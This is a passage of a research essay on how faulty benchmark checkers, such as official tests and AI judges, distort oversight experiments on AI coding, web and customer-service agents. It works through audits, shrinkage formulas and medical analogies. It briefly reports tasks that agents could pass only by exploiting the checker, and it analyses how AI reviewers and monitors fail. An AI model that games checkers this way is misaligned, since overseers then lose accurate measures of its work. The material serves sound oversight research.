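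These rates count faulty tasks rather than wrong verdicts, but the repairs give some idea of how many fail verdicts were wrong. When the researchers added a missing requirement to a task's description, the small model solved the task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its average on unchanged tasks stayed the same. About a quarter of the attempts made before the repairs may therefore have failed only because the agent could not have known the requirement, although the added text may also have helped it find the fix.

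Some hard benchmarks have fewer faults. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 tasks, from a set of 639, that no agent had passed honestly. The reference solution failed on 14 of them. On another eight, the failures were mainly technical, and four could be passed only by exploiting the checker. There was too little evidence that 21 others could be solved. The remaining 78 had a working reference solution and no visible problem.

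That puts the share of invalid tasks between 21% and 38%, well below SWE-Gym's 74%. But the reviewers did not check whether the tests accept correct solutions other than the authors' own. Every SWE-Gym task also has a reference solution that passes, yet the tests for most of the unsolved tasks reject correct fixes. Some of the 78 tasks could have the same fault.

### False passes follow a different pattern

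Zhang and colleagues also looked for false passes in the SWE-Gym tasks that survived their audit. They collected 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, and two AI models judged each one. The researchers counted a false pass only when both models called the patch wrong and a short program showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were false passes. For another 37.3%, the two models did not agree that the patch was correct, but there was no confirmed fault.

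The rate of false passes was between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty, and they were not concentrated on hard tasks. The absolute rate is less certain because the rule can err in both directions. Two human reviewers looked at 15 of the passes it counted as false; one agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12. The rule also misses patches that are merely incomplete.

Experimenters could therefore avoid many false fails in a collection like this by leaving out the tasks that agents never solve, but they would still have the false passes, which matter most for oversight.

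*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) allows a similar comparison for web agents. Six experts labelled 1,302 episodes from four agents on five web benchmarks, without regard to the checker's verdict. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the checkers' passes, but the checkers passed only 55.9% of the episodes that the experts considered successful. In one episode, a user asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent gave the right answer in a full sentence, but the checker accepted only the words "Acadia National Park" and rejected it.

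| Agent | WebArena, success by experts | WebArena, success by checker | WorkArena++, success by experts | WorkArena++, success by checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 18.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 13.8% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 9.2% | 3.5% |

WorkArena++ is a harder version of WorkArena, with tasks that combine several steps. Of the episodes its checkers passed, 83.3% had succeeded. Together with the rates in the table, this implies that the checkers passed only about 20 of 52 successful episodes. On the basic WorkArena tasks, every pass was correct, and Dong and colleagues found no false fails in their WorkArena sample. The harder tasks seem to produce more false passes and more false fails, but WorkArena++ had only about four false passes.

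On WebArena, the checkers underrated the two strongest agents the most. This may be due more to how those agents phrase their answers than to how difficult their work was.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, used the same expert labels to see how false passes vary with task difficulty, measured by how many of the other agents solved the task. The 14 AI judges and the benchmarks' own checkers were all more likely to pass a failed episode if other agents had solved the task. For the AI judges, the average false-pass rate was 12.4% when no other agent had solved it and 23% to 26% when at least one had.

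False passes therefore tended to fall on the easier tasks, the opposite of what the concentration argument predicts. After Li adjusted for differences between agents and benchmarks, the trends shrank by about half, and only four of the 15 were clearly above zero. Li does not report the same figures for false fails, but anyone could compute them from the released labels.

### Episodes that overseers find hard

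How hard a task is for the agent only roughly predicts how hard the episode is for the overseer to judge. An agent can fail a hard task in an obvious way, for example by crashing, or fail an easy one while appearing to succeed. A sandwiching experiment needs episodes that are hard to judge, and few audits have measured checker errors on those.

Li's main analysis comes closest to answering this question. Three AI judges read 8,743 patches that 35 agents had written for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Li compared the judges' verdicts with the test results. A fourth model, GPT-5.5, then reviewed a sample of 489 patches. It saw the task, the original developers' fix and the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts.

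| Verdict of the tests | Verdict of the judges | Patches reviewed | Share on which GPT-5.5 disputed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Majority pass | 175 | 23.4% |
| Pass | Majority fail | 175 | 49.1% |
| Fail | All fail | 69 | 2.9% |
| Pass | All pass | 70 | 2.9% |

If GPT-5.5 is right, the tests are wrong 8 to 17 times as often when the judges disagree with them as when the judges and tests all agree. But GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, in which case it would agree with them too often. No human engineer has reviewed the patches.

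Results from computer-use agents support the same conclusion. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an AI verifier for these agents that passed 28 OSWorld benchmark episodes the official checker had failed. The checker was wrong in about 18 of these (64%), whereas Dong and colleagues found that 14% of all OSWorld fails were false. The two samples differ in their agents and reviewers, so the size of the gap is only a rough estimate.

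However, an overseer can disagree with a checker without finding the episode hard, as with the Acadia answer, which anyone can see is correct. Wrong labels may even be concentrated in cases that a good judge finds clear. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used a group of AI models to recheck four datasets in which people had labelled whether one text was factually consistent with another. Experts then reviewed the labels that the models contradicted. Over two thirds of these labels were human errors when the models were more than 95% confident, but the original label was right more often when the models were less sure.

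Li's results also show how faulty tests can distort the apparent difficulty of judging an episode. On web tasks, with expert labels as the ground truth, the AI judges accepted failed episodes least often when no other agent had solved the task. On SWE-bench, with tests as the ground truth, they accepted failed patches most often on such tasks. The two fields differ in many ways, and unsolved coding tasks may be harder to judge. But one would also expect this reversal if tests on unsolved coding tasks reject correct patches, as they often do in SWE-Gym. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes would then be correct verdicts.

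The judges accepted failed patches from strong agents more often than those from weak agents on the same tasks, so the strong agents' failures are probably harder to spot. Faulty tests could also have produced this gap by wrongly failing strong agents more often. Reassuringly, Li found no sign of this, as GPT-5.5 disputed the tests about equally often for strong and weak agents.

A direct test with human overseers would need episodes that people are known to find hard. *OSReward* (2026), a set of 1,019 computer-use episodes with human labels, includes a hard subset of 284, mostly episodes on which the annotators disagreed. With checker verdicts for all the episodes, a researcher could compare the checker's error rate on the hard subset with its rate on the rest.

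### Tasks with an unclear meaning

Other tasks are hard because people can reasonably disagree about what they require. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate this from other causes of labelling error. In their basic model, the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

where μ is the item's true label, β is error due to the item itself, ρ is the person's stable tendency to err in one direction, and σ is noise from passing causes such as tiredness. Adding more reviewers can average out ρ and σ. It cannot remove β, because an ambiguous item may mislead everyone in the same way. Chew and colleagues also give a second version of the model for tasks with more than one valid reading. In that version, the true label itself can differ from person to person, so there may be no single correct verdict for a checker to match.

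Task descriptions in coding benchmarks are often unclear. In the 2024 review of SWE-bench, at least one developer considered the description seriously underspecified in 38.3% of tasks. Unclear descriptions also caused many of the false fails on SWE-Gym's unsolved tasks. About half of the faults there involved behaviour the task did not ask for, and others came from an unstated name, an exact piece of text or an arbitrary design choice.

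These tasks look hard for the agent, but some become easy once the description is complete. On one task in the software project Moto, the small model failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added one sentence to the description and left the tests unchanged, the model passed seven of eight.

When a task is unclear, it can be impossible to say whether a pass is false. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the written policy forbids the agent from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The checker ignores this rule and looks at the final state of the database. Li had GPT-6 Sol judge whether the agent followed the policy and achieved the customer's goal. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 conversations in which a Claude agent had passed, citing this rule in 31.7% of them. Those passes may be false if following the rule is part of the task, but GPT-6 Sol was too strict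 if only the customer's booking or order matters.

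## What do wrong verdicts do to the measured result?

Wrong verdicts can shrink a protocol's measured gain, hide it almost completely, or make a gain appear where there is none. The effect depends on which episodes the checker gets wrong and on whether overseers tend to make the same mistakes.

An experimenter who treats checker verdicts as ground truth measures how often the overseer agrees with the checker. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly points out that when AI judges are tested on imperfect human labels, the resulting error rates describe the judge's agreement with the human labeller.

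### Errors unrelated to the overseer

Suppose the checker is wrong on a share e of episodes, and overseers find these episodes no harder or easier than the rest. An overseer with true accuracy A agrees with the checker when both are right, which happens on a share A(1 − e) of episodes, and when both are wrong, which happens on (1 − A)e. Two wrong verdicts on the same episode always match, because a verdict can only be pass or fail. The measured accuracy M is the sum:

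M = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + A(1 − 2e)

If the checker's error rate is e, an overseer with perfect true accuracy (A = 1) scores only 1 − e. If a protocol raises true accuracy from A₁ to A₂, the measured gain is (1 − 2e)(A₂ − A₁). With e = 10%, a rise from 70% to 82% appears as a rise from 66% to 75.6%, so a 12-point gain is measured as 9.6 points.

A smaller gain takes more episodes to distinguish from chance, about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many, where e is the checker's error rate. This approximation is good when overseers judge the same episodes under both protocols. Each episode then counts as +1 if they are right only with the new protocol, −1 if they are right only with the old one, and 0 otherwise. A wrong checker verdict flips the sign of a +1 or −1 but doesn't change a 0, so the average shrinks while the spread hardly changes.

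For example, suppose the two protocols lead to different verdicts on 20% of episodes. With a perfect checker, about 100 episodes give an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. With 10% checker error, it takes about 160 episodes, or 1.6 times as many. If each protocol has its own set of episodes, checker error multiplies the number needed by closer to 1.8.

| Checker error | Score of a perfect overseer | Measured size of a 12-point gain | Episodes needed, compared with a perfect checker |
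|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 11.5 points | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 95% | 10.8 points | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 90% | 9.6 points | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 80% | 7.2 points | 2.8 times |
| One third | 67% | 4.0 points | 9 times |

The last row is roughly where SWE-Bench Pro would be on the least favourable reading of Datacurve's audit.

An experimenter who knows e can recover the true gain by dividing the measured gain by 1 − 2e, but this widens the margin of error by the same factor, so the extra episodes are still necessary. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the general rule for comparing two AI models with one imperfect judge. The measured gap in accuracy is the true gap multiplied by J, where J is the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one. If the judge makes both kinds of error at the same rate e, J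 is 1 − 2e. The variance of a corrected estimate grows with 1/J².

The same error rate shrinks the measured gain less in a multiple-choice experiment like Bowman's than in an agent experiment scored pass or fail. With four options, a wrong answer matches a wrong answer key only about one time in three, so the gain is multiplied by 1 − 4e/3. At 10% error, the 12-point gain would still measure 10.4 points.

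### False passes and false fails at different rates

Most of the audited checkers make one kind of error more often than the other. This matters when a protocol improves overseers' judgement of successful episodes but harms their judgement of failed ones, or the reverse. Suppose the checker fails a share a of successful episodes and passes a share b of failed ones. If the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the checker's within each group, the measured change in overseer accuracy is the true change multiplied by 1 − 2a for successful episodes and by 1 − 2b for failed ones.

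Unequal shrinkage can reverse a comparison. Suppose a is 24.0% and b is 8.5%, as on one reading of Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro. Suppose also that half of the episodes succeeded and that a protocol makes overseers more suspicious, so they catch 10 percentage points more of the failures but wrongly reject 12 points more of the successes. Their true accuracy falls by 1 point, but their measured accuracy rises by about 1 point (0.83 × 5 − 0.52 × 6).

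This kind of trade-off happens in practice. Guo and colleagues gave AI reviewers an organised summary of an agent's work that included possible omissions nobody had checked. The reviewers caught more of the defective patches but also rejected more of the acceptable ones.

### Errors concentrated on hard episodes

The examples so far assume that the checker's errors are unrelated to difficulty, but false fails cluster on some hard tasks. In the following invented experiment, the checker is wrong on 2% of easy episodes and 40% of hard ones, and the protocol helps only on the hard ones. The overall error rate is 9.6%, close to the 10% in the first example.

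| Episodes | Share of all episodes | Checker error | True accuracy, before and after | Measured accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 95% and 95% | 93.2% and 93.2% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 50% and 80% | 50% and 56% |
| All | 100% | 9.6% | 86% and 92% | 84.6% and 85.8% |

The protocol turns three in ten hard episodes from wrong to right, a true gain of 6 points overall, but the experiment measures a gain of only 1.2 points. If the checker's 9.6% error rate were spread evenly over all episodes, the measured gain would be about 4.8 points. Detecting the gain takes about 25 times as many episodes as with a perfect checker, compared with about 1.5 times as many if the errors were evenly spread.

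The benchmark's average error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much wrong verdicts distort the measured gain. Only errors on episodes where the two protocols lead to different verdicts affect the gain, because all others cancel out of the comparison. In the invented experiment, all of those episodes are hard, so the relevant error rate is 40%.

If the checker is wrong on more than half of the episodes in a group, 1 − 2e is negative, so a real improvement in that group lowers the measured score. If the checker were wrong on 60% of the hard episodes, it would still be right on 86.4% of all episodes, but the true gain of 6 points would appear as a loss of 1.2 points.

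Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found an error rate above 50% on failed episodes in a scoring setup for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. To compute a verdict, τ-bench resets its database, runs the reference solution, and leaves the resulting database in place. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which uses the verdict immediately. But Chen's setup scored each episode again afterwards, so it scored the database left by the reference solution instead of the one left by the agent.

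The setup recorded 4,194 of 4,320 episodes as passing the database check. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, only 2,883 passed. At least 1,311 of the 1,437 episodes that failed on replay, or 91%, had therefore been recorded as passing. Only about 30% of all the verdicts were wrong, but an overseer who correctly reported a failure would usually have been marked wrong. With these verdicts as ground truth, a protocol that taught overseers to notice failures would have appeared to make them less accurate.

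### When each protocol produces different work

If overseers only judge finished episodes, the experimenter can give every protocol the same episodes and checker verdicts. But Cotra also wanted non-experts to steer the model towards better work. In such an experiment, each protocol produces its own episodes, and the checker may be wrong more often about one protocol's work than another's.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its episodes under both protocols and the checker never passes a failure. If the checker rejects 5% of the successes under one protocol and 15% under the other, the measured success rates are 66.5% and 59.5%, a 7-point gap that comes entirely from the checker. The rejection rates could differ if one protocol encouraged the agent to reorganise code, and the tests then failed because they tried to import a function under its old name.

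Fiedler found a larger distortion on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. The model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two AI judges, which marked the models' answers as right or wrong, put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both results were statistically significant, and more questions would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. The judges had J values of 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's, so they could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

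Chen's replay also affected agents unequally. It lowered their success rates by between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent came first.

### Errors shared by the checker and the overseer

Errors that the checker and overseer share can raise a score above the overseer's true accuracy. Let c be the share of episodes on which both are wrong. Measured accuracy is then

M = A − e + 2c

The score is too high whenever c is more than half of e, that is, when the overseer shares more than half of the checker's mistakes. Suppose the checker is wrong on 10% of episodes and the overseer is wrong on the same ones. The overseer then scores 100% although it is right only 90% of the time, while an overseer that is always right scores 90%.

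Even a moderate correlation between the checker's mistakes and those of assisted people can create a false gain. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. Suppose an AI judge serves as the checker and is wrong on 10% of episodes. People who work alone have a true accuracy of 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the checker's, so they score 66% against its verdicts. If an AI assistant leaves their accuracy at 70% but gives their mistakes a correlation of 0.21 with the checker's, they score about 72%. The experiment shows a gain of almost 6 points even though the assistant has made them no better at oversight.

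In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own provider or family. Experimenters who use an AI judge as the checker should therefore avoid giving overseers an assistant from the judge's family.

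Shared errors can also arise with test suites. An overseer who saw the checker's verdict after each episode could learn, for example, that it fails patches that use unexpected function names. An AI assistant that had memorised a benchmark's original fixes could tell the overseer to reject any patch that differs from them. In both cases, the overseer would get better at predicting the checker's verdicts, and this would appear in the results as better oversight.

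As a deliberately extreme case, Guo and colleagues showed six AI reviewers the official test results and asked them to judge coding agents' patches. Two reviewers classified all 122 held-out episodes correctly. One of them, GPT-4.1, had caught 69% of the defective patches and wrongly rejected 62% of the acceptable ones when it had only the organised summary. But the same official tests defined which patches counted as defective, so a reviewer that copied the test results would have scored 100% however many of those results were wrong.

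The researchers present this as an upper limit on what weak reviewers can achieve with a decisive check, because the official tests would not be available in real use. It is good evidence that the reviewers could read and apply a test report, but it cannot show whether they would notice a mistake in the tests.

### Imperfect reference tests in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, because they usually measure the accuracy of a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an established *reference test* that also makes mistakes. Omurtag and Fenton (2012) point out in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* that such a comparison cannot show a new test to be more accurate than the reference. This is especially awkward when the new test is supposed to be an improvement. Similarly, comparing an overseer's verdicts with a checker's cannot show that the overseer has become more accurate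 than the checker.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a numerical example of how much the choice of reference can matter. In the example, a hypothetical new test detects 80% of typhoid infections and gives a negative result for 90% of uninfected patients, in a group where 20% are infected.

| Reference test | Are its mistakes related to the new test's? | Measured share of infections detected |
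|---|---|---|
| Right 85% of the time for infected and uninfected patients | No | 51% |
| Right 85% of the time for infected and uninfected patients | Yes, with a correlation of 0.7 | 79% |
| Blood culture, which misses half of infections but gives no false alarms | No | 80% |
| Blood culture, which misses half of infections but gives no false alarms | Yes, with a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients | 96% |

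The 51% is low because infections are uncommon. About 41% of the patients the reference labels as infected are not infected, and the new test correctly gives most of them a negative result. Each of those correct results looks like a missed infection.

The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who catches 80% of failed episodes and wrongly rejects 10% of successful ones, when one episode in five fails. If the checker were wrong 15% of the time, the overseer's measured catch rate would fall from 80% to 51%, while measured overall accuracy would fall only from 88% to 76.6%. When failures are uncommon, an experiment that reports catch rates needs a more reliable checker than one that reports only overall accuracy.

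Comparisons between two tests are less vulnerable to wrong verdicts. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated pairs of tests scored against the same imperfect reference. In realistic settings, the estimated difference between the tests had little bias. Strong bias appeared only when one test's mistakes were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not. If an AI judge is the checker, a comparison between AI-assisted and unaided overseers could easily meet that condition.

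This is consistent with the shrinkage formula. With 10% error, a true difference of 3 points shrinks by only 0.6 points, and most studies would be too small to detect that loss. Menten and Lesaffre also found that odds ratios were biased even when the mistakes were unrelated, so experimenters do better to report differences in percentage points.

They then analysed ten studies of two tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a disease caused by a parasite. The reference was a search for the parasite in tissue samples, which misses some infections. When the researchers treated this search as perfect, one test appeared to clear 76–79% of uninfected patients and the other 80–82%. Allowing for missed infections raised these figures to 90–91% and 93–94%. The estimated difference between the tests ranged from 1.5 to 5.3 points before the correction, depending on the method of analysis, and was about 3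 points after it.

Showing overseers the checker's results creates a problem that medicine calls *incorporation bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes this bias, which arises when the test under study forms part of the reference and makes the test look more accurate than it is. In one study of scans for blocked brain shunts, the reference was the surgeons' decision to operate, but the surgeons had already looked at the scans.

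### Which conclusions survive

Wrong verdicts often leave the ranking of protocols unchanged. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the overseers' and its error rate is below 50% in every group of episodes, a protocol that helps in some groups and does no harm in the others still has the higher expected score, and a protocol that makes no difference in any group shows no gain on average. But a protocol that makes overseers better at judging failures and worse at judging successes, or the reverse, can appear to be an improvement when it is worse overall. If the protocol doesn't make overseers worse at judging either, and they are not copying the checker, a clearly positive result is good evidence of a real improvement, which is probably larger than the measured one.

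In simulations with unreliable annotators, *STABLEVAL* (2026) found that every scoring method tested ordered AI agents correctly more than 98.8% of the time, though the order was less stable when the agents were close in quality. Rankings also stayed mostly the same on a real benchmark when Guo corrected the labels of a sample of ImageNet-Hard, the collection of difficult photographs. The best classifier's score rose by 10.5 points, but the rankings before and after had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, meaning that about 95% of pairs of classifiers kept their order.

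Wrong verdicts distort both the overseers' absolute accuracy and their measured gap from expert level. Suppose overseers have a true accuracy of 82% and experts are always right, so the true gap is 18 points. If the checker is wrong 10% of the time, the overseers score 75.6%. The measured gap is then 24.4 points if the experimenter assumes experts would score 100%, or 14.4 points if the checker also grades the experts, who would score 90%.

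Small gains are also unreliable, as coding leaderboards show. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified and rescored 30 agents. The new ranking correlated at 0.79 with the old one, and the paper concluded that the original tests were unreliable for comparing agents.

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) reanalysed the same results in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. The stricter tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passing patches, while neighbouring agents on the leaderboard were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that were not originally tied changed order. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise.

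Before the correction, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, and afterwards only five were. Better verdicts therefore separated a leading group from the rest, though they could not settle the order of agents ranked close together.

An experiment that finds no gain on hard episodes is difficult to interpret for the same reason. Dong, Zhan and Hu calculate that their test, which compares ten agents at once on 500 tasks, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.3 points. With a perfect checker, an oversight experiment of similar sensitivity would have a reasonable chance of finding the 6-point gain in the invented example. With 40% error on the hard episodes, the expected measured gain is only 1.2 points, and the experimenter would probably conclude that a useful protocol had no effect.

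## What have oversight experiments on agents used as truth?

Recent experiments on overseeing agents take their ground truth from official tests, a benchmark's reference answers, faults planted by the researchers, or later user complaints. The experiments that rely on official tests report no audit of the labels, but wrong labels would not necessarily overturn their findings. For example, in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo and colleagues found that weaker AI reviewers were bad at telling good patches from defective ones, and that finding would hold at plausible rates of label error. The perfect scores in the paper are much weaker evidence.

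### The Groundability study

Guo and colleagues asked when a weaker model can decide whether a stronger coding agent has solved its task. They collected 411 real episodes from three agents. Each reviewer read the issue and some evidence about the agent's work, then accepted the patch, rejected it or answered "uncertain". The six reviewers ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, and each verdict was the majority of five votes.

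To label an episode, the researchers removed any changes the agent had made to the tests and ran the official ones. The core set is 154 episodes by GPT-5.4 on two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified. Of these, 53 passed the tests and 101 failed. In 76 of the failures the patch left out something necessary, in nine it broke something that had worked, and in 16 the agent changed no code. The researchers used 32 episodes to settle their methods and kept the other 122 for the final comparison.

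Of the 411 labels, 248 depend on the tests for their accuracy. In the other 163 episodes the agent submitted nothing, and an empty patch certainly doesn't fix the bug. On two sets with 137 empty submissions, Llama still accepted 64 of them when it saw only the issue and the patch, which is a failure of oversight however good the tests are.

The study reports how often each reviewer rejected defective patches and how often it rejected correct ones, because a reviewer that rejected everything would score perfectly on the first measure. The table gives both rates for the 122 episodes. In the first condition, reviewers saw an organised summary of the agent's work, which nobody had checked for omissions. In the second, they also saw the official test results.

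| Reviewer | Summary: defective patches rejected | Summary: correct patches rejected | Test results: defective patches rejected | Test results: correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
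| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

When reviewers had only the summary, none rejected defective patches much more often than correct ones. The largest gap was 10 percentage points, and Llama rejected correct patches slightly more often than defective ones.

Label errors shrink this gap. Let u be the share of patches labelled defective that are really correct, and v the share labelled correct that are really defective. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes, then

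measured gap = (1 − u − v) × true gap

With u = 15% and v = 20%, a measured gap of 10 points means a true gap of about 15. A true gap of 50 points would require u and v to add up to 80%. So the reviewers really were poor at this task, unless the label errors were concentrated on the patches they judged well.

The study's other claim, that larger reviewers were not consistently better, is less well supported. Llama rejected more of the defective patches than Qwen3, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 had the largest gaps between the two rejection rates, at 7 to 10 points, while the three smaller reviewers ranged from −5 to 3. With only 32 correct patches, the margin of error on each gap is around 20 points, so the data can't show whether reviewer size matters. Label errors make any effect of size even harder to detect.

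### When the answer key is also the evidence

The perfect scores of GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 are circular, because the official tests also defined the labels. The instructions made this worse by telling reviewers to reject a patch if the relevant official tests had failed, and to accept it if the tests had passed and no concrete problem was visible.

If seven of the 32 patches labelled correct were false passes, GPT-4.1 would have been right on 115 of 122 episodes, or 94%, but would still have scored 100%. A reviewer that noticed all seven faults would have scored 94%. To find out whether test results make reviewers more accurate, an experimenter would have to score the reviewers against something other than those tests, such as expert verdicts.

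Guo and colleagues call the official results an "upper-bound diagnostic", which is fair if the labels are sound. Otherwise, the perfect scores are an upper bound only on agreement with the tests, and the reviewers' accuracy could be lower.

The reviewers' mistakes in this condition are more informative than the perfect scores. The larger Qwen 2.5 model still rejected 47% of the correct patches. In a follow-up, the researchers examined 198 of its wrong rejections. In 173 of them, the model quoted a line stating that the tests had passed, then concluded that they had failed. Llama did the same in four of its five votes on a PHP patch, and in the fifth it changed "passed" to "failed" in the quotation. These are reading errors whether or not the tests were right. When a test result is decisive, the researchers recommend letting a program act on it instead of asking a small model to interpret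 it.

Their test with deliberate omissions has a similar limit. In 15 of the patches they damaged on purpose, they deleted a branch of the program's logic but left code that still ran. With the organised summary, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these omissions and Llama caught 7%. When the summary also named the missing piece, both caught all 15. An empty section under the same heading did not produce this gain, so the reviewers were responding to the content. The labels come from the deletions, not the test suite, but a reviewer that accepted every hint without checking it would also catch all 15. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows reviewers can use a correct hint but doesn't show that an automatic system can find one.

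### Could the rejected patches really be defective?

The researchers also tested a sequence of checks, which they call a cascade, that doesn't use the official tests. It first rejects empty patches and patches that introduce an error detectable without running the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a test based on the issue and the patch. The cascade keeps this test only if it fails on the original code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then accepts the patch if the test passes on the new code and rejects it if the test fails. Llama judges the remaining patches.

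One of the 122 episodes could not be scored because a file was missing. The published rates imply these results for the other 121:

| Official label | Rejected | Accepted | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 68 | 15 | 6 | 89 |
| Correct | 21 | 4 | 7 | 32 |

The cascade rejected 76% of the defective patches and 66% of the correct ones. It was right on 72 of the 108 patches it decided (67%), while rejecting all 121 would have been right 74% of the time. On 59 Gemini episodes, it rejected 80% of the defective patches and 67% of the correct ones.

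Some of the 21 rejections could be right if the tests passed defective patches. The next table uses false-pass rates from audits described earlier and is based on the assumption that the cascade rejected every false pass, which is the case most favourable to it.

| Assumed rate of false passes | False passes among the 32 | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| 10.8%, the lowest for any agent in *SWE-ABS* | 3 | 18 of 29 (62%) |
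| 23.2%, the highest for any agent in *SWE-ABS* | 7 | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| 26.1%, as in SWE-Gym | 8 | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 49.1% of the 21 rejected, as in Li's sample | 10 | 11 of 22 (50%) |

The last row uses the share of passes that GPT-5.5 disputed when most of Li's AI judges had rejected the patch. That share is probably too high here, because the cascade rejected most patches, correct or defective, so its rejections are weak evidence of a fault. If the cascade caught false passes at the same 76% rate as other defects, seven false passes would lower the share of correct patches rejected only to about 64%.

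Even on the most generous assumption, the cascade rejected half of the correct patches. For the rejection rate to fall below 20%, 19 of the 32 passes would have to be false. Chance matters at least as much as label error, since the study's 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 81%. The conclusion that the cascade is not ready for use therefore still holds.

False fails could have affected another result. When the cascade accepted a patch because it passed the generated test, the official label was also a pass only 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues attribute this to weak generated tests, and show one from a Django task that covered only part of the required behaviour. But an official test that requires something the issue never mentions would produce the same disagreement. Such faults are common among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, so the share of these accepted patches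 that were actually correct could be higher than 30%.

### What other experiments have used

In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) also used official tests as truth. They trained a model called R4P to read an issue and four candidate patches and pick out the correct ones without running any code. On 1,340 patches for SWE-bench Verified, R4P's verdicts matched the test results 72.2% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the model it was built from and 76.2% for GPT-5.

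The R4P paper says one reason for building the model is that tests often miss edge cases and let faulty patches through, but it reports no audit of the test verdicts used to score the model. R4P's training labels came from the tests in SWE-Gym, which reject correct fixes on many hard tasks. R4P may therefore have learned some of the tests' biases, such as rejecting fixes that differ from the original developers' approach, along with what makes a patch correct. The experiment can't show how much of the 10-point improvement came from each.

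Experiments with human overseers have far fewer labels, so each one matters more. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge eight finished tasks by a web agent. Participants judged half of the tasks with the agent's usual record and half with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the usual record and 37 out of 48 with the new interface. The researchers concluded that the interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

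One wrong label could have reversed this small difference. About six people judged each task under each condition. Suppose that on one task, the new interface produced two more verdicts scored as correct than the old one did. If the label on that task was wrong, correcting it would turn an overall lead of two into a deficit of two.

The tasks came from AssistantBench, whose reference answers can go out of date. In an earlier study with three trial designs, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues updated the answers that had changed. They had planned to mark each response as right or wrong, but realised during the study that "insufficient information" was a reasonable response to some tasks. The first author decided which ones before the analysis began. They also noticed that when several answers were reasonable, the benchmark used the one that was easiest to reach. For a question about shipping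 prices, its answer was based on a non-residential address, because choosing a home address meant ticking a box. An overseer who rejected that answer because the parcel might be going to a home would have been marked wrong.

Other researchers avoid relying on a checker by introducing the faults themselves. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

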